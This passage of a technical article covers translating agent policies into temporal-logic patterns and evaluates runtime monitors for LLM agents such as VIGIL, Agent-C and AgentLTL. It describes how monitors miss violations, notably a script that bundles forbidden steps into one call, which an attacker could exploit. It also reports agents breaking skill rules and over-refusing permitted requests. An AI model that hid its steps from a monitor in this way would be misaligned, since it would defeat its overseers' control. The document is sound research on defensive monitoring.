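Vacuous satisfaction can hide a mistake in the rule. If "book" tests for a tool named book_flight and the shop renames the tool create_booking, the trigger never occurs again and every run passes. The four verdicts don't reveal this, because the receipt rule is "currently satisfied" both before any booking and after the agent has sent every receipt. ContrAgent merges even more cases, since its value ACTIVE covers a rule whose trigger has not occurred, a rule with an open duty and a rule whose duty the agent has met.

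Test sets can have the same problem. To measure VIGIL's false alarms, Li and colleagues accepted harmless runs in which the agent followed the rule, nothing triggered the rule, or no checkable rule applied. If the monitor raises no alarm on a run that never triggers the rule, that is weak evidence that it would raise none when an agent triggers the rule and obeys it.

The remedy is to report each response rule as not triggered, fulfilled or broken. The trigger occurred in a run if F book is true of that run, so counting triggered runs takes almost no extra work. The owner can also add tests that must contain a booking, and treat a test without one as failed.

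Counting the runs with a booking is especially useful after someone installs a monitor. If another rule is so strict that it blocks every booking, the share of runs that satisfy the receipt rule rises to 100%. Comparing the counts before and after the change would show that the agent has stopped booking.

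## How does one get from a sentence of policy to the right pattern?

A shop might give its refund agent this rule: "Refunds over $200 need a manager's approval, and the customer must be told." The first half is a precondition and the second a duty, so the sentence needs two patterns:

```
precedence:  ¬refund W approve
response:    G(refund → F tell)
```

Here "refund" is true of a refund call for more than $200, "approve" of a call to the approval tool that returns the manager's approval, and "tell" of a message to the customer about the refund. It is useful to keep the two formulas separate because the verdict on a combined formula wouldn't show which half of the rule the agent broke.

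Choosing the patterns is the easy part. The sentence leaves at least six questions open, and most of the answers change a formula.

### Runs that separate the readings

In the runs below, "request" is a customer message asking for a refund, "refuse" is an approval call that returns a denial from the manager, and "small" is a $150 refund. In the last run, both small refunds are for the same order.

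```
two refunds      approve  refund  tell  refund  tell
early approval   approve  request  refund  tell
told first       request  approve  tell  refund
refusal          request  refuse
small refund     request  small
split refund     request  small  tell  small  tell
```

Each run is acceptable under one reading of the sentence and a violation under another.

| Run | Open question | The two formulas above | Change for the other reading | Verdict after the change |
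|--|--|--|--|--|
| two refunds | Does each refund need its own approval? | true | add G(refund → WX(¬refund W approve)) | false |
| early approval | Must the approval come after the customer's request? | true | add G(request → (¬refund W approve)) | false |
| told first | Must the customer hear before the refund or after it? | false | replace the response with ¬refund W tell | true |
| refusal | Must the customer hear about a refusal? | true | G((refund ∨ refuse) → F tell) | false |
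| small refund | Must the customer hear about small refunds? | true | G((refund ∨ small) → F tell) | false |
| split refund | Does the $200 limit apply to each refund or to the order? | true | a running total for each order | false |

The shop's manager can answer all six questions without reading a formula, by looking at each run and deciding whether the agent behaved properly. For this to work, each run should test only one question. The run with two refunds has a message after each refund, so if the manager says "no", the objection can only be about the approval.

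Sometimes the answer depends on what the approval covered. The manager may accept an early approval given for this customer's refund but reject a blanket approval given in the morning. Neither formula makes that distinction, so asking the question reveals a condition that the rule's author has not yet written down.

A program can also find such runs by turning the two candidate formulas into automata and searching for a run that one accepts and the other rejects. The search needs, as input, which propositions can be true together. For precedence with and without renewal, the shortest separating run found without any information about the shop has only two events, and the first is an approval and a refund at once. With a rule that excludes this, the program finds the useful run: approve, refund, refund.

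### PROPEL's questions

*PROPEL*, by Smith, Avrunin (who also co-wrote the catalogue) and colleagues, presents a tool for this problem. When the team tried to fit the patterns to requirements written in English, the patterns missed some of the differences in interpretation. The catalogue's website explains how to modify its formulas, but only to readers who already know which modification they need and can handle the notation. PROPEL is for people who don't know which modification they need and can't handle the notation.

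Their example is "After the elevator button is pushed, the elevator closes its doors." PROPEL's template for response has six options. Applied to the duty to tell the customer, they become these questions:

- Pre-arity: may several refunds come before one message?
- Post-arity: may the agent tell the customer more than once?
- Immediacy: may other events come between the refund and the message?
- Precedency: may a message come before the first refund?
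- Nullity: may a run contain no refund at all?
- Repeatability: does a refund that comes after the message need a message too?

The six yes-or-no options give 64 variants of one pattern. The catalogue's formula, G(refund → F tell), is the variant with a yes for all six, so people who copy it make those six choices, usually without noticing.

Each template has two forms, and the user can make the choices in either. One is a diagram of an automaton, with dashed arrows for transitions that may or may not belong to the finished rule. The other is a set of restricted English phrases. The core phrase for response, for example, uses "immediately" or "eventually", and further phrases cover nullity, precedency and repetition. Smith and colleagues offer several synonyms for most phrases so that the result sounds natural, but they intend the English to be read with the automaton, which is the exact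 version. Precedence, existence and absence have their own templates, though the one for absence has no options.

With PROPEL's response template, the shop would consider whether one message may cover two refunds, a case missing from the table of runs above. The template has no questions about refusals, small refunds or split refunds, because those questions concern which events count as the trigger, and the template starts from a trigger that is already defined.

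### Prospec and the word "and"

Prospec, a tool from the University of Texas at El Paso, uses questions, definitions and diagrams to guide users to a pattern and scope. Its main addition to the catalogue is the composite proposition, which combines several propositions in one place of a pattern. The user chooses whether at least one of them must hold, all of them at the same moment, each at the step after the previous one, or each some time after the previous one. In each case, the user also chooses between a condition that holds and a change that happens.

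These choices matter because "and" in a requirement can mean any of them. Mondragon and Salamah, in *Supporting Documentation for the 2003 SPS-Prospec Experiment*, list a requirement for a cash machine that must update the account before it gives out the money, returns the card and prints the receipt. Their answer key translates this "and" as "at least one of", since the update has to come before whichever happens first. In another requirement, a train whose command expires must stop propulsion, reconfigure its brakes and apply maximum braking, and the key translates this list as a sequence. The "and" in an agent rule such as "ask before refunding and discounting" also means "at least one of", so a monitor that waits for both actions before checking would let an unapproved refund through.

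Substituting a composite proposition into a catalogue formula can give the wrong result. Salamah, Gates and colleagues, in *Verification of Automatically Generated Pattern-Based LTL Specifications*, show this with a delete button that a program may enable only after the user has logged in as administrator and then opened the main window. "Login, then window" can be written as login ∧ X(¬window U window). Putting this into the formula for existence before "enable" gives:

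```
G ¬enable ∨ (¬enable U (login ∧ X(¬window U window) ∧ ¬enable))
```

The run login, enable, window satisfies this formula, although the button is enabled too early. The formula for the sequence refers to later steps, so it is already true at the login, and after that nothing forbids "enable". Salamah and colleagues define a special "and" that attaches the extra condition to every step of the sequence, which here adds ¬enable at each point up to and including the window's opening. The catalogue's precedence chain repeats its ¬P for the same reason.

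### An answer key for ten sentences

In spring 2003, the Prospec team compared their tool with the catalogue's website. The participants were students, researchers and instructors at three universities who had used neither. After a 30-minute tutorial, each specified five English requirements with one tool and five with the other. The team randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed in which tool they used first and which set of requirements they specified with it, so that neither practice nor an easier set would favour one tool.

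The answer key shows that a sentence's wording only weakly determines its pattern. Two of the ten requirements have almost the same form. One is "A list shall remove all its elements before it can be deleted." The other forbids a spacecraft's transition to certain modes until it has calculated the entry manoeuvre. The key gives precedence for the spacecraft, but for the list it gives absence of deletion in the after-until scope, from when the list is not empty until it is. Unlike a finished calculation, emptying a list can be undone. If a program empties the list, adds an element and then deletes the list, precedence accepts the run because the list was empty once, but the key's formula rejects it.

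A manager's approval could be like either. If the manager can withdraw it, or if it covers an amount that may change, it resembles the list, and the rule needs the same kind of cancellation as the shopping cart.

"If" and "when" are no more reliable as guides to the pattern. When performance is degraded, a scheduler must take one of three measures, and the key classifies this as a response. If free memory is between one and two megabytes, a paging process must run, and the key classifies this as universality for as long as the condition lasts. An agent rule such as "if the customer is a minor, use the restricted catalogue" is also a universality requirement. If it were written as a response, G(minor → F restricted), a single search of the restricted catalogue at the end of the run would satisfy it.

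Mondragon and Salamah tested each answer in the key against a set of test cases and found no counterexample. They accepted "always not P", which seven participants had chosen for one requirement, as equivalent to "never P". Six others had picked precedence in a "before" scope for the requirement about the list, but that pattern needs three propositions and the sentence supplies two. According to the description of the experiment, each set includes an existence requirement, but the key contains none. A score in such an experiment measures agreement with the experimenters' reading, so a participant who disagrees with the key on a sentence like the one about the list may still have understood the logic.

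### Translation by language models

A language model can write a formula for a policy sentence in seconds, so the difficult step is now checking whether the formula is right. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) measured how often models translate English into LTL correctly. They generated 1,475 LTL formulas at random, described each in English by fixed rules, and had three models paraphrase the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the five models they tested, with 67.7% of its translations equivalent to the original formula, or 69.0% when the prompt contained examples. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Some of the formulas were far more complex than any policy, so the results are weak evidence of how well models translate a rule with one precedence and one response.

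Some of the apparent translation errors came from faulty English paraphrases. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that every model had failed to translate and rewrote many of them (29.3% of all paraphrases), which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points. They didn't inspect paraphrases that at least one model had translated as expected, so other faulty ones may remain.

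To guard against wrong translations, their system turns the formula back into English, again by fixed rules, and asks the user to approve the result. This catches a formula that forbids the wrong thing altogether, but it helps less with the open questions about refunds. A faithful rendering of ¬refund W approve is "no refund until a manager approves", which a manager would accept whether or not every refund needs its own approval. Showing the manager the run with two refunds would force them to decide which they meant.

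Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, have a system that does use separating runs. Matthew Dwyer, the first author of the catalogue, is a member of the team. NeuroSTAR works in rounds:

1. Two language models, each at two settings for randomness, write four candidate LTLf formulas from the sentence and a fixed list of propositions.
2. A program rejects any formula with a syntax error or an unknown proposition, and turns the others into automata.
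3. For each candidate, the program picks out runs that only this candidate accepts, and runs that it rejects but another accepts.
4. A language model judges whether the sentence allows each run.
5. The generating models revise their formulas in the light of these judgements.

The rounds end when the candidates agree closely enough. Saha and colleagues expect a model to judge one concrete run more reliably than it can write a whole formula.

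Before testing the system, Saha and colleagues cleaned the existing benchmarks. In one of them, 76% of the test items also appeared in the training data. Others contained ambiguous sentences, such as an instruction to a robot to go first to A, then to B and stay there. The run B, A, B satisfies a loose reading of "first" but violates a strict one, which forbids visiting B before A. The benchmarks' answers consistently followed the loose reading, so Saha and colleagues also tested on versions without the sentences for which the two readings differ. The table gives the share of correct formulas for the two benchmarks with such sentences. ConfoNL consists of instructions to robots, and SynthNL consists of synthetic sentences built from eight patterns. AdaRule is an earlier system that learns translation guidelines from examples.

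| Benchmark | AdaRule | Prompt with five examples | NeuroSTAR |
|--|--|--|--|
| ConfoNL, ambiguous sentences included | 77.6% | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| ConfoNL, ambiguous sentences removed | 88.1% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| SynthNL, ambiguous sentences included | 78.9% | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| SynthNL, ambiguous sentences removed | 81.6% | 97.4% | 100% |

Saha and colleagues report an improvement of 8 to 18 points over AdaRule on the benchmark versions without ambiguous sentences. The improvement over an ordinary prompt to the same models is about three points. Removing the ambiguous sentences from SynthNL made a much larger difference, raising the ordinary prompt's score by 21 points. The models' remaining difficulty on that benchmark was guessing which of two readings was intended.

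A model acting as judge can't resolve this kind of ambiguity because it has only the same sentence to go on. For a company's policy, it would be better to show the separating runs to the person who wrote the rule. If all the candidates interpret the sentence the same way, the program finds no separating run and the ambiguity goes undetected. Saha and colleagues accept this limitation because in their tests the models agreed on a correct formula far more often than on a wrong one.

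### The driving code

Saha and colleagues also translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving code. The sections average 273 words, which is closer to a real policy than ConfoNL's nine-word sentences. The four candidates were equivalent from the start for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% of the ConfoNL sentences. NeuroSTAR reached a final formula for 107 sections, one of which was trivially true. For each of the other 106, the researchers took one shortest run that the formula rejects and judged whether it breaks the law. The run did break the law in 89 cases (84%).

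This check can reveal a formula that forbids too much, but hardly one that forbids too little, because the researchers never looked at runs that a formula accepts. Their showcase formula has such a gap. The law requires drivers to pull over and stop when an emergency vehicle approaches, and to stay there until it has passed. The formula says, in outline:

```
G(approaching → F(stopped ∧ (stopped W passed)))
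```

In one possible run, an ambulance approaches and passes before the car pulls over. The formula is true of this run, although the driver ignored the ambulance, because F sets no deadline and "passed" is already true when the car stops. Saha and colleagues count the F among the formula's strengths because they read it as expressing "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". If the rule instead banned driving past a safe place to stop while the ambulance approaches, it would be a safety property, and this run would violate it.

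The most common limit found was in the list of propositions. A section of a law on aggressive driving describes speeding, following too closely and several other offences, but the list had a single proposition for all of them, so the translation became G ¬aggressive_driving. The pattern is correct, but the formula includes none of the individual offences, so whoever defines "aggressive_driving" has to specify them.

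### A pipeline for agent policies

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, translate whole policies for FORGE, a monitor for agents. Their rules are in Datalog, a language from database research in which a rule derives one fact, such as "deny this call", from others. The translation has four checks:

- A model breaks the policy into numbered requirements, and every Datalog rule must name the requirement it comes from. A program can then find requirements without a rule and rules without a requirement.
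- A model that sees only the Datalog rule, and not the policy, describes the rule in English. The pipeline compares the description with the original requirement. A model that had seen the policy might read the intended meaning into a faulty rule.
- The pipeline compares the rules' assumptions about the system with recorded runs. If a rule looks for a message role or a result field that doesn't exist, it never applies, and no error appears.
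- A language model judges every decision in the recorded runs by the English policy. The developers revise the rules until they match these judgements, or until they have decided that the judge was wrong.

Palumbo and colleagues ran the pipeline five times on the airline policy from τ²-bench, using recorded runs of ten tasks. They then tested an agent under each translated policy on three other tasks, five times each. The agent passed all 15 trials under two of the translated policies, as it did under the policy the researchers had written by hand. Under the other three, it passed 14, 13 and 10. In an earlier round with different settings, the agent passed only about half of its trials under one translated policy.

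Yet every translated policy had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision. Seven of the eight failures came from the same task, in which the policy blocked a cancellation that the airline allows. The airline lets passengers cancel a business-class ticket, a booking less than 24 hours old, or a flight that the airline itself has cancelled. Passengers with travel insurance can also cancel for a covered reason, such as illness. The faulty translations required a covered reason for every cancellation.

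The recorded runs could not have exposed this fault. They contained three decisions about cancellations, and the judge marked all three as violations, so a rule forbidding every cancellation would also have matched its verdicts. The judge used the same underlying model as the translator, so an error they shared would never appear as a disagreement. Describing the rules without looking at the policy did not remove the fault either.

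One more run, in which a business-class passenger confirms a cancellation and gives no reason, would have been enough. Someone has to write such runs from the policy, with one permitted run for each way of qualifying, rather than wait for them to appear in the logs. MENTOR's translation loop similarly generates both allowed and forbidden test runs.

Passing every trial doesn't show that a policy is right, though. The hand-written airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a reservation, but accepts any confirmation given earlier in the conversation, even for a different reservation. This is plain precedence, and it has the weakness seen in the run with two refunds. The researchers' stricter policy for the online shop accepts an earlier confirmation only if it matches the order and the proposed change. The 15 airline trials did not distinguish between these two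 readings.

### The missing word "bulk"

One of VIGIL's false alarms occurred because the system dropped the word "bulk" when translating a calendar rule. Suppose the rule was to ask the user before making bulk changes. The right formula would be ¬bulk_change W confirm, and the translation would be ¬change W confirm. Both are precedence with global scope, so someone who checked only the pattern and scope would find nothing wrong. But a run whose only event is the agent moving one meeting without asking satisfies the first formula and violates the second.

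PROPEL's questions would not have revealed the mistake, because they concern the order of events and leave the user to define those events. Numbering the requirements would not have helped either, because the faulty rule corresponds to a requirement. Comparing several candidate formulas helps only if one of them includes "bulk", which is impossible if the list of propositions has "change" but not "bulk_change". An English description of the finished rule, "the agent asks before any calendar change", is the most likely to reveal the mistake, provided that the person comparing it with the original notices that "bulk" is missing.

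Translating a rule too narrowly is more dangerous than translating it too broadly. If a translation adds "bulk" to a rule that covers every change, the monitor raises no alarm when the agent moves meetings one at a time without asking, and nobody has a reason to recheck the rule. Tests for a rule therefore need forbidden runs that differ from permitted ones in a single detail, such as the number of meetings or an amount just over $200.

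## Which patterns do today's agent policy languages offer, and what do they catch?

Once a shop's manager has chosen a pattern for a rule, somebody has to write the rule in a language that a monitor can run. Research teams have published several such languages since 2025, including VIGIL, AgentLTL, ContrAgent and Agent-C (from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*), which build on patterns or temporal logic. The table shows where their main constructs fit in the catalogue.

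| Language | Construct | Pattern | Scope |
|--|--|--|--|
| VIGIL | absence | Absence | Global |
| VIGIL | precedence | Precedence | Global |
| VIGIL | response | Response | Global |
| VIGIL | bounded response | Response within a fixed number of events | Global |
| VIGIL | resolved | Response, judged on the last version only | Global |
| VIGIL | until | Absence | After-until, opening one event late |
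| Agent-C | Before | Precedence | Global |
| Agent-C | After | Response | Global |
| Agent-C | Seq | Existence of one event followed by another | Global |
| Agent-C | Forall, Exists | Universality, existence | Global |
| AgentLTL | Before | Precedence, and both tools must run | Global |
| AgentLTL | InOrder | Existence of a whole sequence | Global |
| AgentLTL | CalledN | Existence and bounded existence, counting calls | Global |
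| AgentLTL | G, F, X, U, W and others | Any | Any, written by hand |
| ContrAgent | LTLf formulas | Any | Any, written by hand |

VIGIL's "until" is the only ready-made construct with a narrower scope. It can express absence in the "after" scope, because the ban never lifts if no event can match the resolving step. It can also express precedence after an event. In the company-card rule, for example, selecting the card is the trigger, a payment is the forbidden step and a confirmation is the resolving step. The cancellation formula for a changed cart also fits this form.

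None of the four has a ready-made form for "before" or "between", or for existence or a limit within a scope. VIGIL's free formulas offer "at some earlier point" and "at some later point" but not "in between", so VIGIL can't express a limit of three attempts after a failure until a hand-off.

Users of AgentLTL and ContrAgent can write any of these as a formula, but they must get it right without help. For example, both languages define only the strong next operator, so the renewal formula for payments needs ¬X ¬A in place of the weak next, WX A.

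### Formulas that don't match their rules

AgentLTL's Before(confirm, pay) is similar to the precedence pattern, but it is false if either tool never runs, so a run in which the agent never pays violates it. It compares only the first call of each tool, so one confirmation covers every later payment, as in the catalogue's precedence pattern.

The appendix to *AgentLTL* also describes the language's built-in tests as applying to the whole trace. If so, "cite was called" is true at every event of any run that contains a citation, and G(search → F cite) is true of the run cite, search, although no citation follows the search. A worked example in the same appendix scans only the rest of the trace, which would give the right answer. Users can try this two-event run first to see which behavior the language has.

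Xiao and colleagues give a formula for the rule that an agent needs a new confirmation before it sends anything after reading untrusted content:

```
(¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send
```

This is the formula ¬send W confirm, precedence with global scope, which doesn't include reading. The run confirm, read, send satisfies it, although the agent got no new confirmation after reading. A run with only a send violates it, although the agent read nothing. The rule needs the same form as the cancelled confirmation, G(read → (¬send W confirm)).

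### What the languages add

The catalogue leaves the definition of each proposition to the user. The newer languages help with this part, and some of their additions go beyond propositions on a single event:

- **Shared values.** In VIGIL, two patterns can contain the same variable, so a check counts only if it concerned the same file or order. The published rules define this only for forms with two patterns. "Until" has three, so a ban that should cover one order needs a separate statement for each order number.
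- **State outside the trace.** Agent-C's rules can query a database through functions that the tool's developers supply. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants a refund sent to a PayPal account although the order was paid by credit card. The trace may not contain the original payment method, so the monitor looks it up.
- **Assumptions.** A ContrAgent rule has two formulas, one for what the agent must do and one for what its surroundings must supply, such as a working service that reports refund limits. When a rule fails, the report shows whether the fault lay with the agent or its surroundings.

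A state check, like a scope, can allow more than the policy does. The shop's policy lets a refund go to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. Agent-C's condition accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", so a refund could go to someone else's gift card unless the refund tool refuses it.

### How VIGIL decides a rule

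Li and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that processes video from a car's camera. The agent computes an estimate, M, of the camera's motion, uses M to line up successive frames, and marks whatever still moves as a pedestrian or vehicle. One rule requires the agent to validate any intermediate result before a later step uses it. In the recorded run, the agent validated the final output but never M.

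VIGIL reaches its verdict in four steps:

1. A program turns each tool call into a typed event with an action, named arguments, a success or error status, and a short record of the output. A file read through a shell command and one through a dedicated tool become the same action.
2. The program lists every field of every event, together with the order of the events. VIGIL treats this list as complete, so anything missing from it did not happen.
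3. The program turns each rule into one condition per event. For the event that uses M, the condition is that some earlier event validated M.
4. A solver called Z3 receives the facts and the conditions of one rule, and determines whether all of them can be true together. If they can't, it returns a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts. Each condition belongs to one event, so this set names the step that used M.

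Because the facts fix every value in the run, a simple loop over the events would reach the same verdict. The solver adds a short list of the events at fault. For an "until" rule, that list contains the trigger, so after a violated stop rule the owner would see the stop but still have to find the deletion. This matters less during a live run, since the monitor has already identified the waiting call.

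The language model Claude Opus 4.6 writes the rules from the skill's documentation and must build them from the actions, argument names and values that occur in the run. Writing the rules takes 4.05 of the 4.38 seconds that VIGIL needs per run on average, and the solver takes 0.27. An owner can avoid most of the delay by storing the finished rules for each skill.

Writing rules from the run's own vocabulary risks missing the plainest violations, in which the agent skips a required step. Under the language's definition, a step that never occurs matches no event, so a missing check correctly counts as a violation. But the model is also instructed to mark a rule as unsupported if it can't connect the rule to the run. If the agent never called the confirmation tool, the model could discard the confirmation rule. Li and colleagues attribute the violations that VIGIL missed to a different cause,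 steps hidden inside scripts.

### VIGIL's test on 152 runs

Li and colleagues collected 152 runs from two benchmarks of agent skills, SkillsBench and Skill-Inject, and labelled 72 as violations and 80 as benign. They compared VIGIL with three other monitors. AgentSpec and Progent both check each call before the agent makes it, AgentSpec against rules and Progent against a list of permitted calls. The third, Claude Opus 4.6, read the whole run and the policy and gave a verdict. The last two rows of the table show VIGIL with a component removed, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

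| Monitor | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|--|--|--|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| VIGIL without argument values | 46 | 13 |
| VIGIL without policy structure | 65 | 10 |

The abstract reports a false-alarm rate below 10%, but 8 of 80 is exactly 10%. One of the eight authors works at Riema Labs, and the others are at three University of California campuses.

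The choice of runs favours a monitor that reads traces. The researchers counted a run as a violation only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible events in the trace, and they excluded unclear cases. VIGIL's recall (the share of violations it found) of 95.8% therefore applies only to violations that a careful reader can see in the trace.

The researchers also wrote the rules for AgentSpec and Progent. Where a rule depended on earlier events, they approximated it as closely as a check on a single call allows. This is a fair test of single-call monitoring, but someone who knows AgentSpec well might have found better rules. Progent's 47 false alarms come from its list of permitted calls, since a skill's documentation rarely names every harmless command.

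### How much of the result is due to order?

VIGIL and AgentSpec differ in more than how they treat order, so the gap of 35 violations between them doesn't measure how much order contributes. The two experiments with a component removed help a little.

Without argument values, VIGIL can still require one action before another, but it can't tell which file or order the action concerned. A rule that requires validating a result before using it is then nearly useless, because validating any file satisfies it. Recall falls by 31.9 points to 63.9%, only a little above that of the simpler monitors AgentSpec and Progent and slightly below that of the model judge.

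The version of VIGIL without "policy structure" loses only 5.5 points. It lacks an intermediate format that the language model uses when it translates a policy, but it still has the ordering forms precedence, response and "until". Without the intermediate format, the model more often wrote a plain ban on one kind of call where the policy required an order, and this accounts for many of the additional misses. Li and colleagues ran no version without the ordering forms, so the contribution of order alone remains unmeasured.

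Results on two other benchmarks suggest that it depends heavily on the rules. AgentDojo tests whether text hidden in a tool's output can steer an agent into a harmful action, an attack known as prompt injection. SafeAgentBench tests agents that plan physical tasks. Li and colleagues say that one call is usually enough to reveal a violation in either benchmark.

| Monitor | AgentDojo: violations found | AgentDojo: false alarms | SafeAgentBench: violations found | SafeAgentBench: false alarms |
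|--|--|--|--|--|
| VIGIL | 298 | 35 | 234 | 4 |
| AgentSpec | 290 | 41 | 231 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 297 | 34 | 222 | 41 |

VIGIL found 8 more violations than AgentSpec on AgentDojo and 3 more on SafeAgentBench. On AgentDojo, it found one more violation than the judge and raised one more false alarm. An owner whose rules all concern single calls would gain almost nothing from a language that can express the order of calls.

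### Published skills

The study of published skills is better evidence that ordering rules matter in practice. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of skills from companies and open-source catalogues. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. They did not report how many violations VIGIL missed, so the study gives no estimate of recall.

They describe six findings, and four depend on what the agent did earlier. Two of these are the Databricks version check and the repeated Slurm jobs. The third comes from a fuzzing skill bundle by the security company Trail of Bits. Fuzzing means feeding a program random inputs until it crashes. The agent compiled a program with AddressSanitizer, a memory checker that maps over 16 terabytes of virtual address space, and then ran two fuzzers without switching off their memory limits. With the checker compiled in, a fuzzer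 that has a memory limit can miss crashes without any warning. The agent therefore must not start such a fuzzer once it has compiled with the checker, which is an absence rule in the scope "after". No skill in the bundle stated this rule for all the tools together, so the researchers derived it from the checker's documentation.

In the fourth finding, an agent using Anthropic's spreadsheet skill opened a workbook in a mode that loads only the calculated values, and then saved it. Saving in that mode destroys the formulas, and the skill warns against it. The warning is another absence rule with the scope "after", limited to one file.

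The other two cases don't require checking the order of actions. An agent with Cloudflare's skills passed a secret through the shell, which a monitor can detect from a single call. An agent with a Microsoft skill overwrote an existing file despite an instruction never to do so, and to catch this a monitor must check whether the file already exists. Li and colleagues chose these six cases as representative, so four in six is only a rough guide.

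### The archive script

One of VIGIL's three misses shows a limit of every language in the table. A policy required the agent to check an archive's integrity after writing it and before deleting the original file. The agent ran a script, secure_archive.py, that wrote the archive and immediately deleted the original. The archive was also unencrypted because the script's attempt to set a password had no effect.

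As a pattern, the rule is absence in the after-until scope:

```
G(write_archive → (¬delete_original W check))
```

The trace records all this as one event, the call that ran the script. Neither "write_archive" nor "delete_original" is true of any recorded event, so the formula is true. VIGIL treats the trace as complete, so it counts the missing deletion event as proof that the agent deleted nothing and doesn't return "unknown".

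No other pattern or scope would have caught this. The owner could define "delete_original" to include any call that runs a script, but this would in effect ban the script, because the check needs an archive that the script hasn't written yet. That may be the right decision for scripts that nobody has reviewed. Otherwise, the sandbox that runs the script has to record each file operation as an event and be able to pause it, which Li and colleagues name as future work.

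The gap matters more if someone tries to exploit it. VIGIL's threat model includes attackers who control a skill's content, and they could put a forbidden sequence of steps into one script.

### Agent-C's experiments

Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is still generating it. When the tool's name and arguments are complete, a solver checks whether the trace with this call added satisfies the rules. If it doesn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, it can go back to where the model began the tool's name. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it substitutes a call that only records an error message, which the model receives at its next step.

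When the model writes its final text, the solver checks for open duties. The run then ends with the status "safe" or "error", but an error doesn't force the agent to continue.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports tests on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench. It measures conformance, the share of runs that follow the tool-use policy, and utility, the share of tasks that the agent completes while complying with the policy.

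| Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

If the researchers measured conformance with the same formal rules that Agent-C enforces, the 100% result follows from the design, because a call that breaks a rule never runs. The result would then be little evidence of whether the rules capture the written policy. The gain in utility may not mean that the agent finishes more tasks, because a finished task scores nothing if the agent broke a rule along the way.

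The comparison with other monitors shows how much bad blocking can reduce utility. On the shop tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B had a utility of 25.5% alone, 37.4% with AgentSpec, 53.3% with Agent-C and 9.6% with DynaGuard. Agent-C had higher utility than the alternatives in almost all cases. All six authors are at the University of Illinois, and one also works at Meta.

### When AgentLTL's blocking made agents worse

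*AgentLTL* gives the clearest evidence that enforcing an order can lower performance. Its benchmark has twelve procedures, such as loops, branches and lists whose items the agent must process one by one. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like tool_a, so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly and derives rules from that run about branches, arguments, and the order and number of calls. The agent's score is the total weight of the rules it satisfied, and rules on the order and number of calls make up about 73% of the possible weight.

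Seven models each did 360 runs in three settings. In the baseline, the agent ran freely and the program scored it afterwards. Under "block-and-warn", the monitor stopped a violating call and sent a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Under "soft-block", the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table shows how often each model reached the right answer.

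| Model | Alone | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |

Block-and-warn raised the compliance score of five of the seven models but lowered the accuracy of five. Average accuracy still rose by about two points because the gains of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B outweighed the losses of the others. Soft-block lowered the accuracy of all seven models.

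Blocking can make a model less accurate, as it did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On its own, the model gave the right answer in 94% of runs but kept to the full prescribed sequence in only 15%. Under block-and-warn, it kept to the sequence in 66% of runs but got the right answer less often. Since the program derives the rules from a single correct run, another order that leads to the same answer can count as a violation. Such an ordering rule is worth enforcing only if the order matters for some reason besides getting the right answer, as it does when an agent must ask before it pays.

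The enforced rule may also have been stricter than the published one. InOrder requires only that the prescribed sequence occur somewhere in the run, with other calls allowed in between. An agent can always repeat the whole sequence after a mistake, so a violation is certain only when the run ends. Yet the monitor intervened 62,811 times to enforce the order of the full sequence.

Ending a run early can also cause harm that arithmetic tools can't show. If a monitor stops an agent halfway through a bank transfer or a database migration, the half-finished state may be worse than the violation.

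The same score worked well as a training signal. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that gave half its weight to compliance and the rest to correct answers and similarity to the reference run. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and the average run fell from 50.5 tool calls to 9.1. They trained only one model, and it still failed every task that combined nested loops with branches.

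### ContrAgent's experiments

Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a university. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids the customer's request. They ran 40 tasks per domain with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Setting | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|--|--|--|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
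| Agent with the procedure in its prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The agent in the first row was not given the rules, so its 32% is a weak baseline. The monitor's main advantage over the prompted agent is that it refuses far fewer permitted requests. It also adds only 0.135 seconds to a typical task, compared with 0.905 for the longer prompt and 1.34 for the second model.

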